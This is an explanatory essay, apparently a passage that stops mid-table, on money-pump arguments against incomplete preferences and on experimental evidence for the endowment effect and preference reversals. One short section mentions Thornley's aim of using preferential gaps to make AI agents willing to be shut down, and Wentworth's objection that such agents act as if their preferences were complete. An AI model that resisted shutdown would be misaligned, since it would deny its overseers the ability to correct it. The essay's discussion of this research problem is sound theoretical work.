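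Whether an agent notices a fee may depend on how rich she is. Argenziano and Gilboa suggest that $100 amounts to fewer just-noticeable differences for someone with a high income than for someone with a low one. They also describe a scheme in which everyone else gives one person a cent, making the recipient rich without any donor noticing. Similarly, a trader could collect $10,000 by charging a million customers a cent each, without making any of them noticeably poorer. A customer who compared every offer with her starting point would have no reason to object.

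Quality is harder to keep track of than money. A buyer whose coffee gets slightly worse with each delivery can't compare today's cup with last year's unless she has kept a sample, and her memory may not help. Voorhoeve and Binmore suggest that after two similar experiences in a row, a person may remember the first as just like the second. People can also lose time and health in amounts too small to notice. White mentions an extra page of a novel, which takes only 30 seconds and won't ruin a night's sleep, and a doughnut, which makes practically no difference to his weight, health or bank account.

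Percentage charges are a more serious problem because they do involve money, but the payer may never see a bill. A fund that charges 1% a year on savings of $10,000 takes about 27 cents a day, which is less than the balance's usual daily movement. After 30 years, the saver has about 26% less than she would have had without the charge. She could calculate this loss in advance from the percentage, but she might never notice it by watching the balance.

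## What if the agent cannot compare the two goods?

An agent that is indifferent between a paperclip and a pen refuses to pay a dollar to swap one for the other, because it would end up with an equally good item and one dollar less. But an agent can also lack a preference because it cannot compare the two goods, and then it may still have no preference when the pen costs a dollar. If so, its preferences permit it either to keep the paperclip or to pay the dollar and take the pen.

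An agent that cannot compare two goods has a preferential gap, which the completeness axiom rules out. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) quotes the economist Robert Aumann, who wrote in 1962 that completeness was "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms. Gustafsson's *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016) discusses a well-known example that compares a career as a clarinettist with a career in law. It seems reasonable not to judge either career at least as good as the other.

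### The small-improvement test

A single choice between two goods doesn't show whether an agent is indifferent or has a gap, since the agent has to take one of them either way. The usual test is to improve one of the goods slightly. Philosophers including Ronald de Sousa, Joseph Raz and John Broome have used this test, and experimenters have tried versions of it on people.

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, gives two examples. In the first, an agent has no preference between two pots that each contain ten dollar bills. Adding an eleventh bill to one pot makes the agent prefer that pot, which shows that it was indifferent between the original two. In the second, an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album. If it still has no preference when a dollar is added to the egg, it has a preferential gap. The agent must notice that the added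 dollar is an improvement. Otherwise, a coffee drinker who can't taste small differences would also seem to have a gap.

Without a test of this kind, it is easy to confuse ties with gaps. According to *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009), Leonard Savage discussed the difficulty in 1954 and chose to work with the relation "is not preferred to", which treats the two alike. The same paper also lists reasons why someone may fail to compare two things, such as too little time or too much calculation. Gustafsson doesn't count these as gaps if the person would reach a ranking once she made the comparison. He likens her to a calculator, which doesn't store the sum of every pair of numbers but can work out any sum when asked.

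### Two standards of value

A dollar did not settle the woman's choice between Florida and California, and her gap may be of the lasting kind. Suppose she judges holidays by two standards, rest and sights. The Florida trip, A, scores 10 for rest and 2 for sights, written (10, 2), and the California trip, B, scores (2, 10). A fee lowers each score by 1 because it leaves her less to spend on her room and excursions. She prefers one option to another if it scores at least as high on both standards and higher on at least one.

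She dislikes the fee, so she prefers A to A−, which scores (9, 1). But she still can't compare A− with B. A fee would have to take 8 from each score before she could compare them. Florida would then score (2, −6), making it no more restful than California and much worse for sights.

*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* notes that theorists have mostly represented incomplete preferences with a set of utility functions instead of one. A single function can't represent them, as *Why Not Subagents?*, a post on LessWrong, illustrates with pizza. Someone prefers pepperoni to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. If "no preference" meant equal utility, anchovy would be worth the same as both, so pepperoni and mushroom would be worth the same, which contradicts the preference for pepperoni. The traveller's preferences among A, A− and B follow the same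 pattern.

### The Single-Souring Money Pump

A trader can try to collect a fee from her through two exchanges. She has the Florida trip, and he tells her that he will offer to trade it for the California trip, and then offer to trade it back for a fee. If she accepts both offers, her scores go from (10, 2) to (2, 10) to (9, 1). Neither exchange goes against her preferences, but she has paid a fee to end up with the trip she already had.

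Gustafsson calls this the Single-Souring Money Pump, and Thornley traces it to the philosopher Ruth Chang. It is non-forcing because the traveller may refuse either offer. But if she ignored her past choices and the trader kept repeating the same two offers, charging only for the exchange back to Florida, she could lose a great deal. She could go from Florida at (9, 1) to California at (1, 9), then back to Florida at (8, 0), and so on without limit, since the two trips stay 8 points apart on each standard.

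Another interpretation of the clarinet example would protect her. Perhaps her preferences are indeterminate, meaning that she ranks the trips by either rest or sights, but it is unsettled which. She should refuse the first exchange if her standard is rest and the second if it is sights, so she pays only if she switches standards between the two offers.

Suppose she really can't compare the two trips and makes both exchanges. Gustafsson argues that her mistake was accepting the first offer, because by the second the free Florida trip was gone and she didn't prefer California to what she took. He also argues that what she actually does later can't affect whether her first choice was rational, so giving up Florida was a mistake even if she would then have kept California. This is his argument for the rule of precaution, which forbids steps that carry a possible loss and no possible gain.

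Gustafsson concludes that a traveller who swaps Florida for California and then keeps California has chosen irrationally, even though she has lost nothing by either of her standards. He considers the objection that she might be certain how she would make the second choice, and so need no precaution. He replies that his argument assumes nothing about her beliefs.

### The Precaution Money Pump

A traveller who follows the rule keeps her Florida trip, and the trader gets nothing. Gustafsson therefore designed a longer scheme in which following the rule leads her to pay. The trader announces four offers for her Florida trip. The trading ends as soon as she accepts one, and if she declines all four, she keeps Florida at (10, 2).

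| Offer | Scores if she accepts | Where declining could lead | What the rule allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Keep Florida for a fee of 1 | (9, 1) | (8, 0) or (2, 10) | accept |
| 2. Keep Florida for a fee of 2 | (8, 0) | (2, 10) | accept or decline |
| 3. Take California for free | (2, 10) | (1, 9) or (10, 2) | accept |
| 4. Take California for a fee of 1 | (1, 9) | (10, 2) | accept or decline |

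She reasons backwards from the last offer, where she can't compare California minus the fee with Florida and might choose either. If she declined the third offer, she could therefore end up with California minus a fee, which is worse than the free California trip, and she couldn't end up with anything she likes better than that trip. So she would accept the third offer. At the second, she would be choosing between (8, 0) and (2, 10), and again might choose either. If she declined the first offer, she could therefore end up with (8, 0), which is worse than (9, 1), and she couldn't end up with anything she prefers to (9, 1), so the rule requires her to pay at once.

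Gustafsson considers this a forcing pump, and he thinks it could be extended to make her pay a large sum. But it works only on someone who takes the precaution. If she considered each offer separately, she would refuse the first two because both leave her with the same trip and less money. She might foolishly accept the fourth offer after declining the third, but she still wouldn't have paid to keep Florida.

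Several of the scheme's premises are open to dispute:

- Only what is still possible matters to a choice, so an option she has already lost counts for nothing. Gustafsson calls this Decision-Tree Separability.
- Going from Florida to California to Florida minus a fee is irrational as a series, even though the trader could not rely on it.
- If a series of choices is irrational, and the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one of the choices is irrational.
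- Whether a choice is rational does not depend on what the agent will in fact do later.
- If a gap survives a fee on one of the goods, it also survives some fee on the other.
- Preferences that force a loss in one possible situation are irrational in every situation.

The first four produce the rule of precaution. The fifth is true of the traveller but not of an agent whose only limitation is a threshold. Critics have focused on the first.

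### Remembering what one has turned down

Thornley proposes that the agent follow a policy of never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. When the trader offers the traveller Florida minus a fee for her California trip, she remembers that she gave up Florida without the fee, and she refuses. She finishes with Florida or California and never with (9, 1).

The policy also defeats the longer scheme. After declining to keep Florida for a fee of 1, she won't keep it for a fee of 2. If she declines the free California trip, she won't pay for it at the next offer. Declining the first offer can therefore lead only to Florida or California, both free. Neither is worse than (9, 1) and one is better, so by Gustafsson's own backward reasoning, she should not pay.

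Thornley proves that a policy of this kind never makes agents act against their preferences, assuming that their strict preferences are transitive, they know in advance what they will be offered, and they can reason backwards. Suppose an agent can take X or go on to a choice between Y and Z. It goes on only if at least one of Y and Z is no worse than X. The policy could make the agent act against its preferences only by ruling out Y, as worse than X, when the agent prefers Y to Z. But then, by transitivity, Z would also be worse than X, and the agent would not have gone on.

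The assumption about knowing the offers is important. The traveller might exchange Florida for California and then learn that a fire has closed her California hotel. If the trader now offers her Florida minus a fee, which scores (9, 1), her only alternative is to stay at home, which scores (0, 0). Read literally, the policy rules out both options because both are worse than the free Florida trip she gave up, even though she clearly prefers (9, 1) to (0, 0).

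Thornley's post criticises the prediction that advanced AI agents will act like expected-utility maximisers to avoid losing things they value. To make this criticism, he needs to show only that an agent with gaps in its preferences could follow a policy that avoids such losses, not that rationality requires it to do so.

### Choosing between whole plans

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) develops a formal version that can deal with the hotel fire. The paper starts from Strong Maximality, a rule from *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley, 2015). Under this rule, the agent strikes out every option that is worse than another, and then any option it finds exactly as good as one it has struck out. Petersen applies the rule to complete plans, which specify what the agent will do in each eventuality, and adds a second rule for choosing among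 the plans that remain. The agent avoids a plan if that plan was worse than another one available at an earlier point.

At the start of the Single-Souring pump, the traveller can plan to keep the Florida trip, exchange it for the California trip, or make both exchanges and end up with Florida minus a fee. The third plan is worse than the first, so she rules it out. Once she has the California trip, she can't compare it with Florida minus a fee, but the added rule excludes the second exchange because it would complete a plan that was worse at the start than keeping Florida.

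Suppose she knows there is a one-in-ten chance that a fire will close the hotel. If she plans to choose California, but pay a fee to switch to Florida if the hotel closes, her average scores are 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 9 = 2.7 for rest and 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1 for sights. If she plans to stay at home after a fire instead, her average scores are 1.8 and 9. Planning to stay at home is worse on both standards, so if she chooses California and the hotel closes, she pays the fee and goes to Florida.

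Petersen's rule also prevents her from missing certain gains, which Thornley's policy alone does not. Suppose the trader will exchange California for Florida plus a bonus, at (11, 3). Thornley's policy lets her refuse the first exchange and keep plain Florida, since she hasn't yet turned anything down. Petersen's rule excludes that plan because Florida with a bonus was available and is better.

Petersen proves that an agent using his rule avoids both forcing and non-forcing pumps. The result holds for an agent that picks the best plan at each point, as long as the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. The result holds without that condition for an agent that reasons backwards. No such proof covers possibilities that the agent has never considered. The agent may discover too late that it gave up a better option, but Petersen notes that this can also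 happen to an agent with complete preferences.

### Keeping what one has

The economist Truman Bewley proposed a simpler policy in the 1980s, with probability estimates as the standards. Under it, an investor who isn't sure how likely a recession is keeps her present holdings unless a change would be better on every estimate she takes seriously. The traveller can apply the same policy to rest and sights.

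She then refuses to exchange Florida for California, so the Single-Souring pump never starts, and she declines all four offers in the Precaution pump. No series of exchanges with certain outcomes can return her to the same trip with less money, because each exchange she accepts raises at least one of her scores and lowers neither.

But she also refuses California with a bonus worth 7, at (9, 17), and keeps Florida at (10, 2), giving up 15 points for sights to avoid losing one for rest. She won't trade Florida for California in order to trade back for Florida with a bonus, either. Even if she foresees both offers, she knows she would keep the California trip once she had it, so she refuses the first exchange.

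| Policy | Single-Souring pump | Precaution pump | Florida, then California, then Florida plus a bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gustafsson's precaution | Florida | Florida minus a fee | California, or Florida plus the bonus |
| Thornley's policy alone | Florida or California | Florida or California | any of the three |
| Petersen's rule | Florida or California | Florida or California | California, or Florida plus the bonus |
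| Bewley's policy | Florida | Florida | Florida |

*Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020) models an even more cautious agent, which can only approximate the value of complicated options. The agent compares a low estimate of the alternative with a high estimate of what it already has, so it may refuse a change that a precise calculation would favour.

*Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) weakens the conditions on preference. It studies a family of preferences with Bewley's at one extreme and "justifiable" preferences at the other. Under justifiable preferences, one option is at least as good as another if it is at least as good by at least one standard. The traveller would then be indifferent between Florida and California, and between Florida minus a fee and California, but she would still prefer Florida without the fee to Florida with it. Her preferences would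 be complete but not transitive. Preferences between these extremes can violate both axioms.

### Why should a lost option matter?

Gustafsson answered policies like these in his book, before Thornley and Petersen wrote their posts. In one version, which he calls the Conservative Approach, an agent that has adopted a plan follows it as long as it doesn't prefer to do otherwise. He agrees that this never requires anyone to act against a preference, and that his argument for completeness would fail if rationality required this approach.

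At the fourth offer, the traveller must choose between Florida and California minus a fee. She had planned not to pay for California because she could have had it for free. That chance is gone, and she doesn't prefer Florida to California minus the fee. The only consideration against paying is the free trip she can no longer have, which Gustafsson regards as a sunk cost. If two travellers have the same options and preferences, he sees no reason why their histories should make a choice irrational for only one of them.

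This objection has some force against Thornley's policy and Petersen's added rule. An agent following either has to remember what it turned down, and may refuse an offer today that it would have accepted with a different past. Bewley's policy needs no record of refused offers, but it treats what the agent already has differently from what it could have. *On Money-Pump Arguments*, a blog post critical of Gustafsson's book, points out that the same choice can be redescribed so that the option the agent was keeping becomes the one on offer. Bewley's agent would then choose differently, even though the possible results are the same. The post also rejects Separability outright, arguing that agents do better in some problems by considering branches they can no longer reach.

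It doesn't follow that the traveller will lose money. She can follow Thornley's policy without believing that rationality requires it, just as someone may always choose the left of two identical tins. If she knows she will follow it, she has no reason to pay the trader at the start to protect her from her own later choices. Gustafsson can still say that her preferences don't rule out the losing series, which he thinks is enough to make those preferences suspect. But the Precaution pump gives little reason to predict that agents with gaps will lose money, since they can avoid the loss by following the policy, without giving up anything they prefer.

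### Do the gaps disappear with use?

In a comment on Petersen's post, John Wentworth raised a different worry, that the agent in effect picks one acceptable plan at the start and from then on behaves as if it had complete preferences. The traveller who gave up Florida and refuses Florida minus a fee acts just like someone who ranks California above Florida. This mattered to Wentworth because Thornley wanted to use gaps in preferences to make AI agents willing to be shut down.

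Petersen answers that a plan isn't a ranking. He compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it sets off towards the hay, its destination is predictable, but on another day it might have gone to the water. Similarly, the traveller choosing among plain Florida, Florida with a bonus, and California might pick California this year and Florida with the bonus next year. If these choices meant that the two options were tied, she would have to prefer California to plain Florida, and she doesn't. Wentworth replied that he was interested in the preferences that an agent's behaviour reveals. Wentworth's description seems right within a single series of trades, and Petersen's example needs at least two series.

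Unforeseen offers can reduce the agent's freedom further, since each option it has turned down may exclude others later. But Petersen proves that the agent can always choose freely between the best options in each group if the options divide into groups where all options in the same group are comparable and no options from different groups are. Trips to Florida at different prices could be one group and trips to California another. This result doesn't cover every case of incomparability. If fees can reach 8 points, the traveller can compare an expensive Florida trip with both plain Florida and California, but she still can't compare those two with each other. Her options then no longer divide into separate groups.

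### When a coin decides which trip she gets

The trader may also be able to exploit the traveller with gambles. Suppose she has a ticket that sends her to Florida if a coin lands heads and to California if it lands tails. The trader offers, for a fee, to swap it for a ticket with the trips reversed. Whichever way the coin lands, she won't prefer the trip she gave up to the one she gets, even after the fee, because she can't compare them. If she pays for that reason, and then pays again to swap back, she has her original ticket and has lost two fees however the coin lands.

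Francis and Gustafsson (2025) discuss gambles with this structure in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*. They reject a principle they call Statewise Maximality, which would permit the first exchange. It says that someone need not prefer one gamble to another if there is no state in which she would prefer its outcome. They defend Stochastic Dominance, which requires her to prefer a gamble that offers the same chances of better outcomes. Both tickets give her an even chance of each trip, so by this principle she should prefer the one without the fee.

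She reaches the same conclusion if she averages the scores on each standard, since either ticket is worth (6, 6) and the fee reduces this to (5, 5). But if a trip to Texas scores (5, 5), averaging makes her prefer either ticket to that trip, even though she prefers neither Florida nor California to it. This violates Negative Dominance, the principle that someone who prefers one gamble to another must prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* proves that, over a rich enough range of options, incomplete preferences can't satisfy both this principle and the independence axiom.

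A trader could use the Texas trip to collect a fee. The agent would pay half a point to exchange the trip for a ticket, which would still be worth (5.5, 5.5) after the fee. If the coin lands heads, she has Florida at (9.5, 1.5), and the trader offers Texas back for nothing. Because she has paid the fee, Texas would leave her at (4.5, 4.5). She can't compare that with what she has, so accepting is consistent with her preferences. The same is true if the coin lands tails. Thornley's policy would stop her from accepting, because she has already turned down Texas at (5, 5).

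## Do people refuse free trades and accept costly ones?

An agent that is indifferent between a paperclip and a pen won't pay a dollar to swap them but has no objection to a free swap. Economists test whether people behave the same way by giving each person one of two similar goods at random and then offering a free exchange. If owning a good doesn't change what it is worth to someone, about half the people should accept. Suppose 60% of a class prefer mugs and the other 40% prefer chocolate. Then 40% of the students given a mug will want to trade, and so will 60% of those given chocolate. If the two groups are the same size, half of all the students will trade, whatever the split of tastes.

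Knetsch (1989), in *The Endowment Effect and Evidence of Nonreversible Indifference Curves*, gave 76 students at the University of Victoria a coffee mug each, had them fill in a short questionnaire, and then offered each a large Swiss chocolate bar in exchange for the mug. Another 87 students started with the chocolate and could exchange it for a mug. To trade, a student only had to hold up a piece of coloured paper, and an experimenter made the exchange on the spot. A third group of 55 started with neither item and chose one.

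| Students | Took or kept the mug | Took or kept the chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| Started with a mug | 89% | 11% |
| Started with chocolate | 10% | 90% |
| Started with neither | 56% | 44% |

If the owners had shared the third group's preferences, 44% of the mug owners and 56% of the chocolate owners would have traded, but only about one in ten did. Economists call this the endowment effect, Richard Thaler's 1980 term for the tendency to value a good more once one owns it.

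The prediction that half the students will trade assumes that everyone has a preference, or that students with no preference trade half the time. But a student who finds the two items equally good may as well keep the one they have. If every indifferent student did that, 79% of the class would have to be indifferent to produce the trading rate Knetsch saw. That seems far too many for goods as different as a mug and a chocolate bar, though the experiment can't rule it out.

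Asking for prices is a better test of indifference, because someone who is indifferent between a mug and $4 should sell the mug for slightly more than $4 and buy it for slightly less. In a second test, Knetsch gave 41 students two small chocolate bars and asked for the least money they would accept for them. He gave another 39 students two dollars and asked how many bars they would require in exchange. On average, a bar was worth $1.83 to the students who owned the bars and $0.90 to those who had the money. Some of this difference may come from rounding, since owners had to answer in whole dollars and the others in numbers of bars, and anyone who rounded up would seem to value what she already had more than she did.

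### Tokens with a known value

In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) tested whether people trade so little because trading has some hidden cost. They ran markets for tokens before the markets for real goods. A token's only value was a cash amount, which varied from person to person between $0.25 and $8.75. If trading were costly or the rules were confusing, people would trade too few tokens as well.

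The first experiment had 44 students at Cornell University, half owners and half buyers. Each student marked on a form whether they would trade at each listed price, and the experimenters worked out the price at which supply met demand. After three token markets, they used the same procedure for coffee mugs that cost $6 in the university bookstore, and then for boxed pens that cost $3.98.

| Good | Predicted trades per market | Actual trades per market | Actual as a share of predicted |
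|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 11 | 12, 11 and 10 | 100% |
| Mugs | 11 | about 2 on average | 20% |
| Pens | 11 | 4 or 5 on average | 41% |

Across the first four experiments, students made 91% of the predicted trades in tokens and 31% of those in goods. The typical seller of a mug or pen asked for more than twice what the typical buyer offered. Students took part in four or five markets for the same good, but they did not trade more in the later ones.

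Some readers suspected that the students were misstating their values to influence the price. In a later experiment, Kahneman and his co-authors drew the price at random so that nobody could gain by misstating. The median seller still wanted $5.75 for a mug, the median buyer offered $2.25, and only 6 of the predicted 14.5 trades took place. A hidden trading cost could explain this gap only if a mug were worth about $4 to both sides and trading it cost each of them $1.75. Such a large cost is hard to believe, because when pairs of students bargained over tickets worth $1.50 to the seller and $2.00 to the buyer, 21 of 26 pairs traded for a combined gain of only 50 cents. Kahneman and his co-authors also remark that a real commission of 25 cents would not have changed the mug results much.

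However, the token trades can't test whether the effort of deciding what a mug is worth makes people reluctant to trade it. Tokens don't require that effort, because their owners know exactly what they are worth. The commenter on *Money pumping* who demanded a 10% gain before trading counted the effort of working out one's preferences as part of the cost of an exchange.

In another experiment, some students owned a mug and could sell it, while others, called choosers, had no mug and chose between a mug and cash at each price. Both groups could leave with either a mug or the money, so their decisions were equally hard. But the median seller valued the mug at $7.12 and the median chooser at only $3.12, close to the median buyer's $2.87. The effort of deciding therefore can't explain the difference unless people who find a decision hard tend to keep what they have.

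Kahneman and his co-authors attribute the difference to loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. On this account, giving up a mug counted about 2.3 times as much as getting one ($7.12 divided by $3.12). Paying money hardly counted as a loss, since buyers valued a mug nearly as highly as choosers did.

### Has the endowment effect held up?

The economist John List found a weaker endowment effect only among people with intensive market experience. He studied exchanges of sports collectors' items in 2003, and exchanges of mugs and chocolate bars among people from the sports-card market in 2004. In the second study, intensive experience meant making eleven or more trades a month. These traders might have learned to see a mug as something to exchange, much like a token. Or people who part easily with their possessions may be the ones who become frequent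 traders.

Plott and Zeiler (2005), in *Asymmetries in Exchange Behavior Incorrectly Interpreted as Evidence of Prospect Theory*, argued that results like Knetsch's depend on the experimenter's procedures and are not evidence of loss aversion. A student might see the mug as a gift and think it rude to return it, or assume that the experimenter gave her the better item. In a separate study of buying and selling prices, Plott and Zeiler attributed the gap between the two prices to participants misunderstanding the task. This is plausible because in ordinary bargaining people gain by asking for more than a thing is worth to them and by offering less.

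In *The willingness to pay-willingness to accept gap*, Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015) tried to replicate Plott and Zeiler's result on prices and failed. Another paper's conclusion is its title, *Game form misconceptions are not necessary for a willingness-to-pay vs. willingness-to-accept gap*. Misunderstanding may well add to the gap in some experiments, but it doesn't seem to explain all of it.

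*The Endowment Effect in the General Population* (Fehr and Kübler, 2022) reports what is probably the most informative test of free exchange, which was part of a representative survey of German households. Interviewers gave each household either a microfibre towel or a notebook with a pen, both worth about 5 euros, and offered to swap it at the end of the interview, following procedures that Plott and Zeiler had recommended. In about 2,800 decisions, 38% of people with a towel and 28% of people with a notebook traded. The overall rate of 32% is well below half, but three times the rate in Knetsch's classroom.

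The size of the effect depends on how one measures it. Charles-Cadogan (2026), in *Reference Dependence and the Structure of the WTA/WTP Gap*, cites a 2002 review by Horowitz and McConnell in which selling prices averaged about seven times buying prices. But the gap is especially large for goods without a market, such as clean air, and for mugs the ratio is usually between two and three. In a 2014 meta-analysis, Tunçel and Hammitt found a smaller gap for lotteries than for other goods, with a lower bound close to zero. In *Owning leads to valuing*, Białek, Gao and colleagues combined 26 samples with 3,024 participants to study the closely related mere-ownership effect, and estimated that ownership raises people's valuations by 0.57 standard deviations (range 0.46 to 0.69).

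Researchers agree less about the cause. A review, *The Endowment Effect* (2013), still considered loss aversion the leading explanation. In the model that Fehr and Kübler use, someone who owns a towel trades it for a notebook only if

u(notebook) ≥ u(towel) · (1 + ηλ)/(1 + η),

where λ is the weight of a loss compared with an equal gain, and η is how much the person cares about gains and losses as such. If λ is 2 and η is 1, the notebook has to be worth 50% more than the towel. People with a higher λ should therefore trade less. But when Fehr and Kübler measured loss aversion with questions about hypothetical gambles, it had no relation to who traded. According to Charles-Cadogan, Chapman and co-authors also found no correlation in large representative samples in 2024. People may be loss-averse about possessions without being loss-averse about gambles, so these results weaken the explanation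 without refuting it.

Fehr and Kübler also tested the idea that people count giving something up as a loss only if they expected to keep it. They told half the households at the start that they would be able to trade. If expectations mattered, these households should have traded more often, but they didn't.

Other explanations do not involve loss aversion. David Gal argues, according to Wikipedia's *Endowment effect*, that neither buyers nor sellers know exactly what a mug is worth to them, so there is a range of prices at which neither has much reason to trade. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues similarly proposed in 2024 that people are unsure how to weigh one good against another and choose cautiously. Both accounts describe something like the preferential gap of the woman who can't compare Florida with California and keeps the trip she has.

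### Who is indifferent, and who is attached?

A trading rate of 32% could also mean that 36% of the German households were indifferent and kept what they had, while the rest traded whenever they had received the item they liked less. That much indifference seems plausible between two free household items of the same price. The interviewers could have tested for it by offering households a cent to swap.

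Leonard Savage suggested a test of this kind in 1954, and *Revealed preference and indifferent selection* (Danan, 2006) explains and formalizes it. If someone keeps her notebook although she likes the towel equally well, any bonus for taking the towel, however small, should make her trade. If she prefers the notebook, a small enough bonus should not. As with fees, a single offer can't show which is true, so the observer has to keep lowering the bonus.

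Danan distinguishes what an agent would select from what she likes. He assumes that she always selects an option she strictly prefers, but may select either option when she is indifferent. Suppose she chooses between baskets of apples and pears by taking the one with more fruit or, if the totals are equal, the one with more apples. She always takes 3 apples and 2 pears over 2 apples and 3 pears. She may like apples better, or she may care only about the amount of fruit and use apples to break ties.

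To decide between these possibilities, Danan adds two assumptions about her tastes. The first is continuity, which means that very small changes to the options do not reverse a strict preference. The second is that if one option is at least as good as another, some tiny change to it will make it strictly better. Under these assumptions, she likes option a at least as much as option b exactly when she would choose over b either a itself or options arbitrarily close to a. In practice, this means checking whether a tiny change makes her switch. She takes the second basket once the thinnest slice of pear is added to it, so the two baskets were tied.

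Danan does not assume that preferences are transitive, so an observer could use the test on the agent with the pen, the paperclip and the penny. But his second assumption is that a small bonus breaks every tie, which the critics of transitivity whom Gustafsson discusses deny. Danan also assumes completeness. Someone who can't compare two options may refuse a small bonus just as firmly as someone with a strict preference, and an observer using the test would then mistake her inability to compare the options for a preference.

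To tell these cases apart, an experimenter would also have to vary what people own. The table shows what to expect from someone who keeps a mug instead of trading it for chocolate when there is no bonus.

| Why she keeps the mug | If offered chocolate and a cent for it | If she had started with chocolate and could get a mug and a cent | If she owned neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is indifferent | trades | trades | takes whichever comes with a cent |
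| She prefers mugs | keeps the mug | trades | takes the mug |
| She can't compare them and stays put when unsure | keeps the mug | keeps the chocolate | may take either |
| She is attached to what she owns | keeps the mug | keeps the chocolate | takes the one she likes better, if there is one |

The third row is Bewley's policy of keeping what one has unless a change is clearly better. To an observer, it looks like the inaction range of a trader who faces a fee, although here the exchange is free. It is hard to distinguish from attachment by watching owners, because both lead them to refuse trades in either direction.

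One way to avoid this is to give participants no starting item and instead let them pay to delay their choice. Someone who prefers one option, or finds two options equally good, has no reason to pay for a delay unless she expects to learn something. In a 2006 experiment on gambles, Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer charged participants a small fee to postpone choosing and concluded that their preferences were significantly incomplete. The result fits a gap in preferences, but people may also pay for a delay because they dislike deciding or hope to understand the gambles better later.

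Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl (2019) instead let participants leave the choice between two gambles to a random device. One gamble had a known chance of winning, which the researchers varied, and the other had an unknown chance. Someone with complete preferences who always likes a better chance should be indifferent at no more than one value of the known chance. Many participants used the device at several values. They may have been unable to compare the gambles or may have liked to randomise.

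Santiago Sautua (2017) studied people who already held one of two gambles. They tended strongly to keep it, which he attributed equally to fear of regret and to difficulty comparing gambles with unclear odds. So gaps in preferences and attachment to the status quo may both lead people to refuse a free trade, and we can't tell from the refusal alone which did.

### Paying for a swap that gains nothing

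People also accept trades they should refuse. In *On The Cognitive Foundations of Trade*, Magnani and Oprea (2026) ran an experiment in which most participants did this. Two people each hold an object, one red and one blue. One object is worth $10 and the other $2 to whoever holds it at the end, but neither person knows which is which. Each privately receives a clue about which colour is worth more, and the clue is right 70% of the time. They then decide separately whether to swap. If both agree, they exchange objects and each pays the experimenter $2.

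A swap can't benefit the two traders as a pair, because the objects are worth $12 together whoever holds them, and swapping costs $4 in total. It can still look attractive to one trader. Suppose Ann has the red object and her clue points to blue. Going by the clue alone, her object is worth 0.3 × $10 + 0.7 × $2 = $4.40 on average, and the blue one is worth $7.60. After paying her $2 share of the cost, she would seem to gain $1.20.

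But the swap happens only if Ben agrees too. If he also follows his clue, he agrees only when it says that Ann's red object is the valuable one. So when both agree, their clues contradict each other, each object is equally likely to be worth $10, and both are worth $6 on average. Ann would pay $2 to exchange objects of equal average value, like the agent that pays to swap a paperclip for a pen. Magnani and Oprea prove that two rational people who understand each other's reasoning will never trade in this game if there is any fee, whatever their attitude to risk.

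The experiment had 250 online participants. Each person decided in advance what to do for every clue they might receive and, in part of the experiment, also for every clue their partner might receive.

| What the participant knows | Share who agreed to swap |
|---|---|
| Own clue favours the swap, partner's clue unknown | 66% |
| Own clue favours the swap, partner's clue is against it | 32% |
| Own clue is against the swap, partner's clue favours it | 18% |

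In the second situation, participants could see the contradictory clues that Ann should have worked out for herself, and half as many agreed to trade. Magnani and Oprea conclude that people trade mainly because they don't consider what their partner's willingness to trade implies about the partner's clue, and estimate that this affected between 33% and 54% of participants.

The second and third situations contain the same information, one clue in each direction, so people who weighed the clues equally would have agreed equally often. The difference of 14 percentage points suggests that some participants paid more attention to their own clue. Magnani and Oprea also found inconsistent choices. A third of participants agreed to swap at least once when their own clue pointed against it, but only five did so in all three such situations. These look like random errors, similar to those of Luce's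 agent that sometimes picks the worse option.

Several other explanations did not fit the results. People who answered every question about the rules correctly traded about as much as the rest, and so did people who thought highly of their partner's intelligence. Those who scored well on a reasoning test traded slightly more often. Risk aversion can't be the reason, because the two objects are equally risky.

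Economists often attribute excessive trading to overconfidence, so Magnani and Oprea repeated the experiment with clues whose accuracy depended on the participant's own score in the reasoning test. When the two clues contradicted each other and the participant's own clue favoured the swap, 50% agreed to it, up from 32%. People who rated themselves above their partners were no more likely than others to give their own clue extra weight, which suggests that overconfidence did not cause the increase. Magnani and Oprea think that a clue based on one's own ability attracts more attention.

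Ann's loss comes from a mistaken belief, not from her preferences, so this is not a money pump in the strict sense. The result is also compatible with the endowment effect, even though one group trades too little and the other too much. Like the tokens, the red and blue objects are worth only the cash they bring, and Kahneman and his co-authors expected people not to become attached to such goods.

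Participants received no feedback during the experiment, so they had no chance to discover that their swaps were losing money. In an earlier experiment from 2008, which used a more complicated market, Angrisani and co-authors found that long experience substantially reduced this kind of trading.

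## How much money can be taken from real people?

The people who paid $2 to swap a red object for a blue one had mistaken beliefs, whereas a money pump exploits inconsistent preferences. In the 1960s, psychologists used pairs of bets to bring out such preferences.

### A likely small prize or an unlikely large one

In each pair of bets, one gives a good chance of a modest prize and the other gives a smaller chance of a much larger prize. Many people choose the first bet over the second, but put a higher price on the second when they price each bet separately. *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) credits Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein with first reporting this "preference reversal" in 1968. Choosing the second bet but pricing the first higher is relatively rare, which suggests that carelessness isn't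 the only cause.

Lichtenstein once tried to talk a student through a money pump built from his own answers. Decision Research's *Interview Conducted by Dr. Sarah Lichtenstein* dates the conversation to May 1968, and a transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic gives the details. These were the two bets:

| | If he wins | If he loses | Average result | His latest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | 11 chances in 36 of gaining 1,600 points | 150 points lost | 385 points | 550 points |
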